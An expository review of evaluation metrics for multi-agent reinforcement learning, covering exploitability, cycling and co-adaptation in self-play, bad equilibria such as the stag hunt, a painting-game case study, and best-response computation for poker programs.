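# Evaluation Metrics for Detecting Degenerate Equilibria in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

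## Degenerate equilibria and the limits of average reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which is one play of the game. The average episode reward is the mean of this total over many episodes, and researchers usually look first at a plot of it against training time.

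Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point to the main complication: to each agent the environment appears to shift, because the other agents are part of it and their behaviour changes as they learn. In self-play, an agent's opponents or partners are copies of itself, current or past. Self-play produced programs that outplay people at Go, chess, poker and some video games. It gives a learner an opponent of about its own strength at every stage, but that opponent also shares its blind spots. (For a full introduction to the field there is a free textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024).)

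A degenerate equilibrium is a stable training outcome that scores acceptably on the recorded measure but is not the play that the game requires or its designer intended. Only some of these outcomes are equilibria in the game-theoretic sense, and whether an outcome is one affects which measurements can detect it.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. In a general-sum game both sides can gain or both can lose. A best response is a policy that earns a player the most when the other players' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) relates this to training. If every agent but one is frozen, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning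 problem. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve its reward in this problem when the others are frozen.

Trained policies rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers want to know how far away they are. For two-player zero-sum games the standard answer is exploitability. Let J(π₁, π₂) stand for the reward player 1 can expect when the players use policies π₁ and π₂; player 2 then expects the negative of that number. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula:

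exploitability = ½ × [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The first term is the highest payoff player 1 could get against player 2's policy using any policy π₁′, and the second is the lowest payoff player 2 could force on player 1's policy using any policy π₂′. Half the difference is what a worst-case opponent would earn on average if it played half its games in each seat. Exploitability is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. If the rules favour one seat, that advantage enters both terms and cancels.

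*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) uses the same formula, and *EMAgnet* (2026) describes the quantity as the players' mean incentive to deviate to a best response. Other work reports the sum of the players' possible gains, called NashConv. With two players, NashConv is twice the mean, so readers comparing papers need to check which one each paper reports.

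Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, both players average zero against each other. Player 1 could instead average 0.25 by always playing paper, which would win half the games, lose a quarter and draw a quarter. Paper is the best response, since always playing rock would earn 0 and always playing scissors −0.25. By symmetry, player 2 could hold player 1 to −0.25, so exploitability is ½ × (0.25 − (−0.25)) = 0.25.

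### Three runs with the same reward

In three self-play runs of the same game, one agent might learn to choose uniformly at random and another to always play rock. The third might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, each time learning the reply that beats its previous checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training).

| Run | Average reward in self-play | Wins against previous checkpoint | Exploitability |
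|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | one third | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | none, all draws | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors in turn | 0 | 100% | 1 |

By the formula, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the largest value possible in this game. Player 1 could earn 1 by switching to paper, player 2 could force −1 on player 1 in the same way, and half of 1 − (−1) is 1. Every checkpoint in the cycling run has the same exploitability, since each plays a single move.

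Average reward does not distinguish the three runs. Win rate against the previous checkpoint ranks them wrongly, because the cycling run appears to improve steadily while the run that has solved the game appears to make no progress. The cause is non-transitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Elo, a score of relative strength computed from match results, can have the same problem. *ELO Rating System*, a page in the manual for Unity's machine-learning toolkit, recommends tracking Elo instead of cumulative reward in adversarial games, and says that Elo should rise steadily when training goes well. But if each checkpoint started with its predecessor's rating and then played only that predecessor, the cycling run's rating would also rise throughout the run.

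No single checkpoint from the cycling run is a good policy, but a mixture of them is. Choosing one of the three checkpoints at random before each game produces a mixture that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and has zero exploitability. Many classical convergence results concern this kind of average. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wants the sides to match while the other wants them to differ. Each agent keeps a tally of the other's past choices and plays the best response to it, a rule called fictitious play. After 20,000 steps, each agent had shown heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium of one half. At every step, however, each agent's current policy was either always heads or always tails, with the maximum exploitability of 1. Keeping only the final checkpoint would therefore have discarded the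 near-equilibrium average policy.

### Why a flat curve means less with several learners

The zeros in the table would appear in any two-player zero-sum game, not just rock-paper-scissors. If player 1's expected return is J, player 2's is −J, so the average over both seats is zero for every pair of policies, from beginners to perfect players. Averaging over the seats in a self-play log therefore gives no information about the policies.

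One player's average reward can change during training, but it reflects that player's performance relative to an opponent whose policy is also changing. A rise may mean that the player improved or that its opponent got worse. A flat curve may mean that both improved together, both got worse, or neither changed.

A plateau in average reward is better evidence of convergence in single-agent training than in multi-agent training. With one agent, the environment is stationary, so average reward depends only on the agent's policy. The agent may have stopped at a mediocre policy, but gradient ascent on one smooth objective cannot cycle. With several learners, there is generally no single objective that all of them are maximizing.

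Garrido-Merchán gives a two-number example in which the players move away from the equilibrium instead. Player 1 controls x and receives xy; player 2 controls y and receives −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player repeatedly takes a step of size 0.1 in the direction that raises its own payoff, player 1 adds 0.1y to x and player 2 subtracts 0.1x from y. Each joint update rotates the point (x, y) around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from it by √1.01, or about 1.005. Starting from (1, 1), the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in two hundred updates. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it, but changing the learning rule can reverse it. If the players take a trial step, compute their gradients there and apply those gradients at the original point, the distance shrinks from 1.41 to 0.52 over two hundred updates.

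The same drift appears in rock-paper-scissors. Garrido-Merchán ran two agents on multiplicative weights, a standard rule that shifts probability towards actions with higher accumulated payoffs. One agent began by playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other with 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, so both started near the equilibrium of one third each. Over 2,000 steps, their distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202, measured as a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions are). The first agent's probability of playing rock fell from 0.40 to 0.138. The pair's mean reward was zero at every step, but a plot of the current policies' exploitability would have shown a rise.

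Plain self-play does not necessarily cycle. Rudolph and colleagues compared learning algorithms on five imperfect-information games, in which players lack some of each other's information or move simultaneously. Across 7,000 training runs, methods built on game-theoretic convergence results did not achieve lower exploitability than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase reward. The ordinary methods needed proper tuning, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons gave too little weight to the term that rewards randomness in the policy. This is good evidence that cycling can often be avoided in games of that size. However, the researchers could establish the result only by computing exploitability, so it gives no reason to trust the reward curve.

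### Four outcomes under one label

"Degenerate equilibrium" covers at least four situations: co-adapted policies that are not an equilibrium, cycles, true equilibria with bad results, and exploits of the reward or simulator. A measurement that detects one can miss another.

Co-adaptation means that agents trained together become fitted to each other's particular habits. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two agents that always play rock never lose to each other, but either would lose every game to an opponent that plays paper. Any exploration would soon turn up paper in such a small game. In a long game, the winning reply may be a sequence of moves that neither agent has reason to try, so the pair can keep the same strategies indefinitely. Measuring exploitability reveals this weakness in principle, but in a large game it requires finding or approximating a best response, which is a research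 topic of its own.

In cooperative tasks, two partners may develop a private signalling habit that neither could improve on alone. Their policies then form an equilibrium, so a test for gains from changing one policy detects no problem, even though each partner may be useless with anyone else. To measure this, Garrido-Merchán recommends cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

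In a cycle, the policies keep changing even though the recorded average reward is stable. Agents that can represent only deterministic policies cannot express the fifty-fifty solution to matching pennies, so they cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails for as long as training continues. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints hides the problem, as the table showed, so detecting it requires comparing more distant ones. In the rock-paper-scissors run, each checkpoint beats the one before it, loses to the one two back and draws with the one three back. Researchers have tools for detecting such patterns across many checkpoints.

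A run can also converge to a true Nash equilibrium that is bad for the agents. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two cooperating players earn 3 each and two defecting players earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A metric based on the gain from deviating therefore rates mutual defection as better than mutual cooperation. The gain is 0 under mutual defection but 2 under mutual cooperation, because either cooperator could move from 3 to 5 by defecting.

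In the stag hunt, the good outcome is also an equilibrium. Two players who hunt a stag together earn 4 each, a player who hunts hare earns 3 regardless of what the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone earns 1. The game is in equilibrium when both players hunt stag or when both hunt hare. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) uses a version of this game to show why convergence to an equilibrium is too weak a standard for self-play.

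Learning may even favour the worse of the two equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculated the long-run behaviour of agents that revise their choices one at a time, usually picking the action with the higher payoff but sometimes erring. With frequent errors, the pair hunts hare 43% of the time and stag 26%. With rarer errors, the figures are 85% and 12%, and when errors are almost absent, the pair hunts hare 99.995% of the time. Because these are long-run figures, more training would not change them. Hare is favoured because a hare hunter loses nothing when the partner errs, whereas a stag hunter's payoff drops from 4 to 1.

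Average reward is informative in both games if one knows what reward was attainable. A curve that levels off at 3 looks healthy unless one knows that a central planner could have got 4. An equilibrium can also benefit the agents but harm the designer or the public, as when competing sellers learn to keep prices high. The agents' own reward does not reveal this harm.

The remaining possibility is that the agents have found a flaw in the reward or the simulator. The standard example involves a single learner. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large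 circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the episode to faulty reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which policy is optimal. They leave the optimal policy unchanged if they are potential-based, meaning that the agent in effect loses on leaving a position what it gained on reaching it, so going in circles earns nothing extra. The points for targets were not potential-based, and circling became the best policy available.

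The boat scored well on the programmed reward, and more training would only have refined its loop. A count of finished races would have revealed the problem immediately. Several agents can likewise reach an exact equilibrium of a game whose rewards are flawed. Exploitability would not detect this, because it is calculated from the programmed payoffs.

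## A painting game: steady win rate, collapsing skill

Counting finished races would have exposed the boat's loop. The equivalent measure in a two-player game is the win rate, which means little unless the opponent is known. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) reports a training run in which an agent's win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% while its win rate against a random player fell from 73.5% to 21.6%.

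### The game and the collapse

Two agents, Pink and Green, play on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles and act simultaneously. On each step, an agent either moves one tile in any of four directions or locks the tile it is standing on for the rest of the game. An agent claims any tile it stands on, even one the opponent holds, unless the opponent has locked it. After 250 steps, the agent with more tiles wins, and fewer than 2% of games are draws. The starting positions mirror each other, and in 1,000 games between two random players, each side won half.

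At every step each agent received this reward:

reward = 0.1 × (net change in own tiles) + 0.5 × (new locks) + (on the last step) 1 for a win or −1 for a loss

The first two terms are shaping rewards, like the boat's points for targets. They add up over a whole game, ignoring discounting, to about a tenth of a point for each tile the agent holds at the end and half a point for each lock it places. These terms make the total reward non-zero-sum, even though the reward for winning or losing is zero-sum. Suppose one agent wins by 60 tiles to 40 without locking any, while the loser locks 30. The winner collects 6 + 1 = 7 points and the loser 4 + 15 − 1 = 18.

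Each agent had its own neural network and trained only against the other, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Against a player that chose actions uniformly at random, Pink won 73.5% of its games at episode 8,000 but only 21.6% at episode 12,000. Two random players split their games evenly, so by then Pink would have done better by moving at random. Its win rate over the latest 100 training games against Green stayed near 50% throughout.

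That second number could not have registered a decline shared by both agents. Like average reward in a zero-sum game, it depends only on how the two players compare. The Elo formula puts Pink's chance of winning at 1 / (1 + 10^((G − P)/400)), where P is Pink's rating and G is its opponent's. If both ratings drop from 1,500 to 1,200, G − P is still zero and the chance is still one half.

Researchers who evolve competing robots have known about a version of this problem for decades. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) connects it to the "Red Queen", a name the biologist Van Valen took in 1973 from the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. The flat win rate in the painting game may have hidden a decline on both sides, but Singh tested only Pink, and only against the random player, so Pink at episode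 12,000 might still have beaten Pink at episode 8,000.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish the possibilities by changing the opponent. They define local progress as improvement against current opponents, historical progress as improvement against opponents from earlier in the same run, and global progress as improvement against all possible opponents. Testing against all possible opponents is impossible, so they estimate global progress with opponents from independent runs. The win rate between training partners measures local progress at most. Historical progress does not guarantee global progress. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots trained against an archive of past opponents kept improving against the archive but ended up less effective than robots trained without it.

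### When the scoreboard repeats the reward

An earlier version of the painting agent won only 26.8% of its games against the random player after 84,000 training episodes. Singh traced this to five faults in the code, three of which mainly affected learning: the agents received no reward for winning, their inputs mixed positions from 0 to 9 with a step counter running to 250, and the method for crediting early moves with later rewards discounted rewards at the end of the game to about 8% of their value.

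The remaining two faults also corrupted the measurements. An agent received 0.05 points for each lock it had placed, and received them again on every later step. Five locks in place by step 50 therefore earned 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50 points, while owning the entire board earned only 10 points in tile rewards. The code also chose the winner by total reward, so an agent with five early locks could have been recorded as the winner against an opponent that held the other 95 tiles.

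A win rate computed this way is derived from the reward, so it cannot serve as an independent check on it. The corrected code counts tiles on the final board. Singh lists the faulty win detection among the causes of the 26.8% result, so part of that figure may reflect scoring errors rather than poor play. This version may also have had another fault, because episode rewards reached ±10,000, while the lock bonus as described could not exceed 1,250 even if one agent had locked all 100 tiles at the start.

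### Training against the test

To remedy the collapse, Singh replaces Green with the random player in 20% of training episodes. (Leagues such as the one in *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) also mix in fixed opponents.) Across ten 12,000-episode runs with different seeds, the win rate against the random player averaged 77.1%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range of 55.7% to 93.9%. Further single runs each kept the random opponents but removed one of the other corrections.

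| Version of the agent | Random player's share of training | Runs | Wins against random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, five faults | none | 1 | 26.8% |
| Faults fixed, episode 8,000 | none | 1 | 73.5% |
| Same run, episode 12,000 | none | 1 | 21.6% |
| Faults fixed, random player added | 20% | 10 | 77.1% (mean) |
| As above, no reward for winning | 20% | 1 | 87.1% |
| As above, inputs not rescaled | 20% | 1 | 12.6% |
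| As above, old method of crediting moves | 20% | 1 | 9.6% |

The improvement from 21.6% to 77.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. In the collapsed run, the random player was a held-out opponent, one Pink had never met in training. In the ten later runs, Pink had played it about 2,400 times. Those runs show that practice against the random player improves results against it, but they don't test generalization. A better test would use a hand-written painting strategy or agents from the other nine seeds.

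The evidence for the collapse comes from one run. Singh reports a very small p-value for the difference, but the calculation treats 21.6% as a known constant. Ten repetitions without the random player might have ranged as widely as the ten with it. Exact figures are available for only two points on the collapsed run's curve, so the run could also have been cycling, with episode 12,000 near a low point.

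The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the idea that random opponents prevent the collapse, since both agents met the random player in a fifth of their episodes and still lost to it badly. By episode 8,400, the agent with unscaled inputs was winning 97–100% of its recent self-play games. Singh takes this as the same overfitting at higher speed, but its partner was losing nearly every game and so was hardly keeping pace. The evaluation script, which the instructions use for all these agents, may also have rescaled the inputs of an agent trained on raw ones. The 12.6% would then be partly an artefact.

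Across the ten seeds, the correlation between Pink's self-play win rate and its win rate against the random player was 0.47. With ten points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.85, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Five runs had self-play win rates between 55.4% and 56.3%, but their win rates against the random player ranged from 55.7% to 80.6%.

Even this modest correlation may be inflated, because the self-play win rate may already include part of the result it is supposed to predict. If the training log included the games against the random player, a Pink that won half its games against Green and 77.1% of the others would have a logged win rate of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 77.1, or 55.4%. Half the seeds recorded win rates close to that.

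### Was the collapsed pair in equilibrium?

Singh describes the collapsed pair as "a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly-specialised policies". This cannot be right for the game of winning and losing. The game is symmetric, so either player can copy the other's policy and break even on average. Neither player can therefore average less than zero at an equilibrium, and since their payoffs sum to zero, both must average exactly zero. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) uses the same fact to analyse variants of rock-paper-scissors.

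No opponent can therefore average more than zero against an equilibrium policy, because switching to that opponent's policy would otherwise be a profitable deviation. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for such games, describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence" for this reason. An equilibrium Pink would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent, but the actual Pink won only 21.6% of its games against a random player. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and ignoring draws, the random player averaged about 0.57 per game. A best response would average at least as much, so Pink was far from equilibrium.

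The claim might still hold for the game defined by the shaped reward. That game is general-sum, and an equilibrium policy in a general-sum game isn't guaranteed to do well against opponents from outside the equilibrium. Another possible explanation, then, is that Pink and Green had learned to collect reward in a way that did not win games. Each lock is worth half a point, and the difference between winning and losing is 2 points. If two agents each locked half the board, each would collect about 30 points, the top of the range that Singh reports after the corrections.

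I would be a mistake to lean on this explanation too heavily, though, because locked tiles also count towards winning.

The run with no reward for winning learned only from tiles and locks, and it beat the random player 87.1% of the time. So chasing the shaped reward does not by itself produce a losing player, at least when training includes random opponents. Logging Pink's reward, tiles and locks in the games behind the 21.6% win rate would help explain why it won so few. High reward would suggest that Pink was exploiting the reward, and low reward would suggest that its policy had stopped working against opponents other than Green.

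Excessive predictability is another candidate. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained PPO agents on a four-player card game and found that they often put more than 90% probability on a single action, even in ambiguous positions. A moderate bonus for randomness raised the win rate against a hand-written strategy from 37.1% to 43.5% (an equally skilled player would win 25%). A nearly deterministic painting agent could repeat a useless move for many steps once an opponent led it somewhere unfamiliar.

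### What a random opponent can reveal

Testing a policy against a random player takes little compute and proves that the policy is far from equilibrium if it loses, but a win proves little. In Big 2, the agent without the randomness bonus won 85.4% against random players and 37.1% against the hand-written strategy. Random play also leads to unusual positions. *Minibal* (2026), a study of programs that try to match their opponent's level, reports that evaluations learned in self-play become less reliable against much weaker players, because the positions differ so much from those in training. A poor result against a random player may therefore be weak evidence of how the policy plays against competent ones.

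A pool of fixed opponents at several levels is more informative. *ShuttleArena* (2026), for example, tests frozen checkpoints of badminton agents against such a pool, with 200 rallies per pairing. The pool belongs in evaluation whether or not it helps in training. Patwa found that ordinary self-play gave better results against all three outside opponents than training against old checkpoints or against the hand-written strategy alone. The self-play agent won 43.5% against the hand-written strategy, while the agent trained only against that strategy won 37.8%. These results come from single seeds and short training runs, but they count against any general rule that self-play needs outside opponents mixed in.

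### Measuring adaptation with a handicap

Fixed opponents also let researchers measure how much of a loss comes from the other side's learning. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) does this in Kuhn poker. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice, and a player facing a bet must call or fold. At equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, or about 0.056.

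Halfway through training, Kujur took away the first player's ability to bet or call, so the player had to check and then fold to any bet. It lost 0.228 chips a hand against a fixed equilibrium opponent and 0.926 against an opponent that kept learning.

Both numbers can be checked by hand. After a check, the equilibrium opponent always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack one time in three. It wins 1 chip with the king and breaks even on average with the queen. With the jack, it wins 1 chip when it bluffs and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of −1/3. The mean over the three cards is 2/9, or 0.222. A learning opponent learns that betting with any card wins the chip. Because the learners in this experiment acted at random 15% of the time, it bets on 92.5% of hands and averages zero on the rest, which gives a loss of 0.925.

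The gap of about 0.70 chips a hand is the loss caused by the opponent's adaptation. Kujur calls it co-adaptation, although the handicapped player had no choices left and only its opponent could adapt. When both players stopped learning at the rule change, the loss was 0.141. The fixed-opponent and frozen results come from five seeds each and the self-play result from twenty, but the hand calculation strongly supports the main comparison. The handicap is extreme. When the first player still had one decision, whether to call or fold, it lost only 0.065, and restoring all its actions brought the loss back to 0.025.

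The reward curve did show the damage in this case, because only one side was handicapped. In the painting game, the same comparison could reveal a weakness that the partner win rate hid. A researcher would freeze Pink at episode 12,000 and play it first against a frozen Green, then against a Green that continues to train. If Pink's win rate dropped sharply against the training Green, its even record had depended on Green's current habits. With enough training, the second Green would approach a best response to Pink, and its reward would approach the maximum that any opponent could get against Pink.

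## Poker and similar games: measuring exploitability

A Green that keeps training against a frozen Pink gets closer to a best response, but researchers can't tell from its reward how close it is. In a small enough game, they can calculate the best response exactly, without training. Most of this work has been on card and dice games. Players in these games have to hide what they hold, so good play usually requires some randomness, and a predictable program can lose heavily to an opponent that knows its habits.

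### Exact exploitability by hand

The calculation starts with two fixed policies, one for each seat. For each seat, a program finds the best response to the other seat's policy by traversing the game tree, which contains every possible deal and sequence of actions. The response can depend only on the player's information state, meaning its own cards and the actions it has seen. A player with a queen must therefore make the same choice whether the opponent holds a jack or a king.

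*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes how to compute a best response to a frozen policy. At the end of each line of play, the program takes the deals that the responding player can't tell apart, multiplies the payoff in each by the probability that chance and the frozen policy would lead there, and adds the results. It then works back towards the start of the game, keeping the action with the highest value where the responding player acts and adding up the branches where chance or the opponent acts. The total at the start is what the best response earns.

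Kuhn poker, the three-card game in which Kujur tested handicaps, has only 12 information states, so the whole calculation can be done by hand. Suppose both players choose each action half the time. If player 1 bets with the king, it wins 1 chip when player 2 folds and 2 when player 2 calls, an average of 1.5. With the queen, a bet wins 1 chip after a fold and breaks even on average after a call, because the caller is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so the average is 0.5. With the jack, a bet wins 1 or loses 2, an average of −0.5, which is still better than checking and losing 1. Averaged over the three cards, player 1 wins 1/2 chip per hand.

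Player 2 faces a bet in half the hands. Its best reply is to call with the king or queen and fold the jack, which yields an average of 2 chips with the king, 0 with the queen and −1 with the jack. In the other half, player 1 checks, and player 2's best reply is to bet with any card, which yields an average of 1.5 chips with the king, 0.5 with the queen and −0.5 with the jack. Averaged over all hands, player 2 wins 5/12 of a chip per hand.

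| Best reply by | Against | King | Queen | Jack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | random play | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1/2 |
| Player 2 | random play | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 5/12 |
| Player 1 | equilibrium play | 1.17 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −1/18 |
| Player 2 | equilibrium play | 1.17 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1/18 |

The exploitability of random play is half the sum of the two best replies, ½ × (1/2 + 5/12) = 11/24, or about 0.46 chips a hand. At equilibrium the two best replies earn −1/18 and 1/18, which cancel, so exploitability is zero. The 1/18 of a chip is what player 1 loses by having to act first. (Kuhn poker has several equilibria. In the one used here, player 1 always checks, then folds the jack to a bet, calls with the queen one time in three and always calls with the king.)

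The probability weights matter in the equilibrium rows. Player 2 bets with every king but bluffs with only a third of its jacks. When player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 2 therefore has the king three times in four. Calling then averages ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding. A program that weighted the two cards equally would compute the call's value as 0 and wrongly report a gain from calling.

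Player 1's reward curve would be a misleading measure of progress in this game. If training took both players from random to perfect play, player 1's average reward would fall from 0.125 to −0.056 chips, while exploitability would fall from 0.46 to zero.

### Tournament programs for limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game with a full deck and fixed bet sizes. It has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and a computer that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years to traverse the game tree once. Until 2011, researchers could therefore compare serious poker programs only by playing them against each other.

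Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day on 72 processors while still computing exploitability exactly. Most of the saving came from walking a smaller tree containing only what both players can see. At each point of that tree, the program handles all of a player's possible hands together (up to 1,326) and looks up the frozen policy's probabilities once instead of once per hand. Treating equivalent suits as the same shrank the tree by a further factor of 21.5, and a faster way of comparing hands at the end of play made the computation 7.7 times faster.

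The method was applied to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (elimination version) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | | 300 |
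| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |
| Folding every hand | | 750 |

Human professionals aim to win about 50 of these units a hand, so even the best program had a large weakness. Exploitability and tournament results evidently measure different things. Rockhopper beat one version of Hyperborean by only 3 units but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field, although a worst-case opponent could have taken 399 units a hand from it. Johanson and colleagues also note that an opponent who doesn't know the full strategy in advance is unlikely to win the worst-case amount.

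Most of these programs came from solving a simplified game that treats similar hands as the same hand. In a further experiment, exploitability within the simplified game kept falling as the solver ran, but exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting, which would not have been visible from measurements in the simplified game alone.

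Measuring exploitability also helped researchers build better poker programs. By 2015, a program called Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years of computation.

### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of its remaining chips, and the competition's version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for any computer to traverse. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore replaced the full best response with local best response, an approximation that takes little computation.

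The method requires access to the frozen program's action probabilities. At the start of a hand, every pair of private cards that the program could hold is equally likely. After each of the program's actions, the method looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each pair and updates the pairs' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action that would earn the most if either the program folded at once or both players checked and called to the end. This forecast is crude, but the method still plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

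Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from the 2016 competition. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. In the competition, the margins between the top three programs had all been below 0.024 big blinds per hand. The winner was not tested because its developers couldn't support the test before the paper's deadline, but Lisý and Bowling expected its exploitability to be high.

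Second-placed Slumbot had beaten third-placed Act1 in their match, but local best response won at least 4,020 from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. Because these are lower bounds, they don't prove that Act1 was less exploitable, but they do show that a narrow tournament result is weak evidence of worst-case performance.

### Exact measurement for trained networks

Until recently, researchers who trained neural networks on such games could either measure exploitability exactly in very small games, such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, or play large games and compare win rates. Rudolph and colleagues consider both options unsatisfactory. A network can do well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities for a few situations that recur constantly, but in a large game it has to handle situations it has never seen.

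They therefore wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. One is Liar's Dice, in which two players roll dice in secret and bid on how many of them show a given face. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board), played on three-by-three boards with the opponent's moves hidden. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again. The software uses a representation about a thousand times smaller than the full game tree and calculates exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds, so a researcher could do it for every checkpoint.

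The comparison covered seven algorithms. PPO, PPG and MMD are policy-gradient methods. NFSP trains best responses to an average of past play, PSRO trains best responses to an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies, and ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimization, the standard technique for solving poker. R-NaD penalizes distance from a reference policy, which it updates periodically. For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds, which reduces the risk of choosing settings that did well by luck. In total, there were 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps.

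The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was poor in most games, and in four of the five, at least half its initial tuning settings had an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher, where 1 is the maximum. The exception was ordinary Dark Hex, where some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium. It may have helped that the first player in that game has a strategy that always wins and needs no randomness.

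Head-to-head matches gave similar results. The table shows PPO's average return per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, with each side moving first in half the games.

| Game | Information states | PPO v MMD | PPO v NFSP | PPO v ESCHER | PPO v PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
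| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Rudolph and colleagues used exploitability to choose which policies played these matches, which partly explains the agreement. But a clear defeat still sets a minimum for the loser's exploitability. PSRO's loss of 0.49 to PPO in Liar's Dice means its exploitability is at least 0.49, just as Pink's losses to the random player set a minimum for Pink.

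A draw does not show how far either agent is from equilibrium. PPO and MMD tied in Abrupt Dark Hex, where a separate check of the code measured MMD's exploitability at around 0.20. Conventional solvers, which keep a separate entry for every information state and need the full rules of the game, reached about 0.001. So although the policy-gradient methods won this comparison, only the exploitability figures show that they were still some way from equilibrium.

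Testing an agent against an equilibrium strategy can miss most of the agent's weakness. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy described above wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand from a random player when the two alternate seats. A best response wins 11/24, about four times as much. The equilibrium strategy wins less because it profits only from mistakes that lose chips against it.

Tuning mattered a great deal. The bonus for randomness worked best with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

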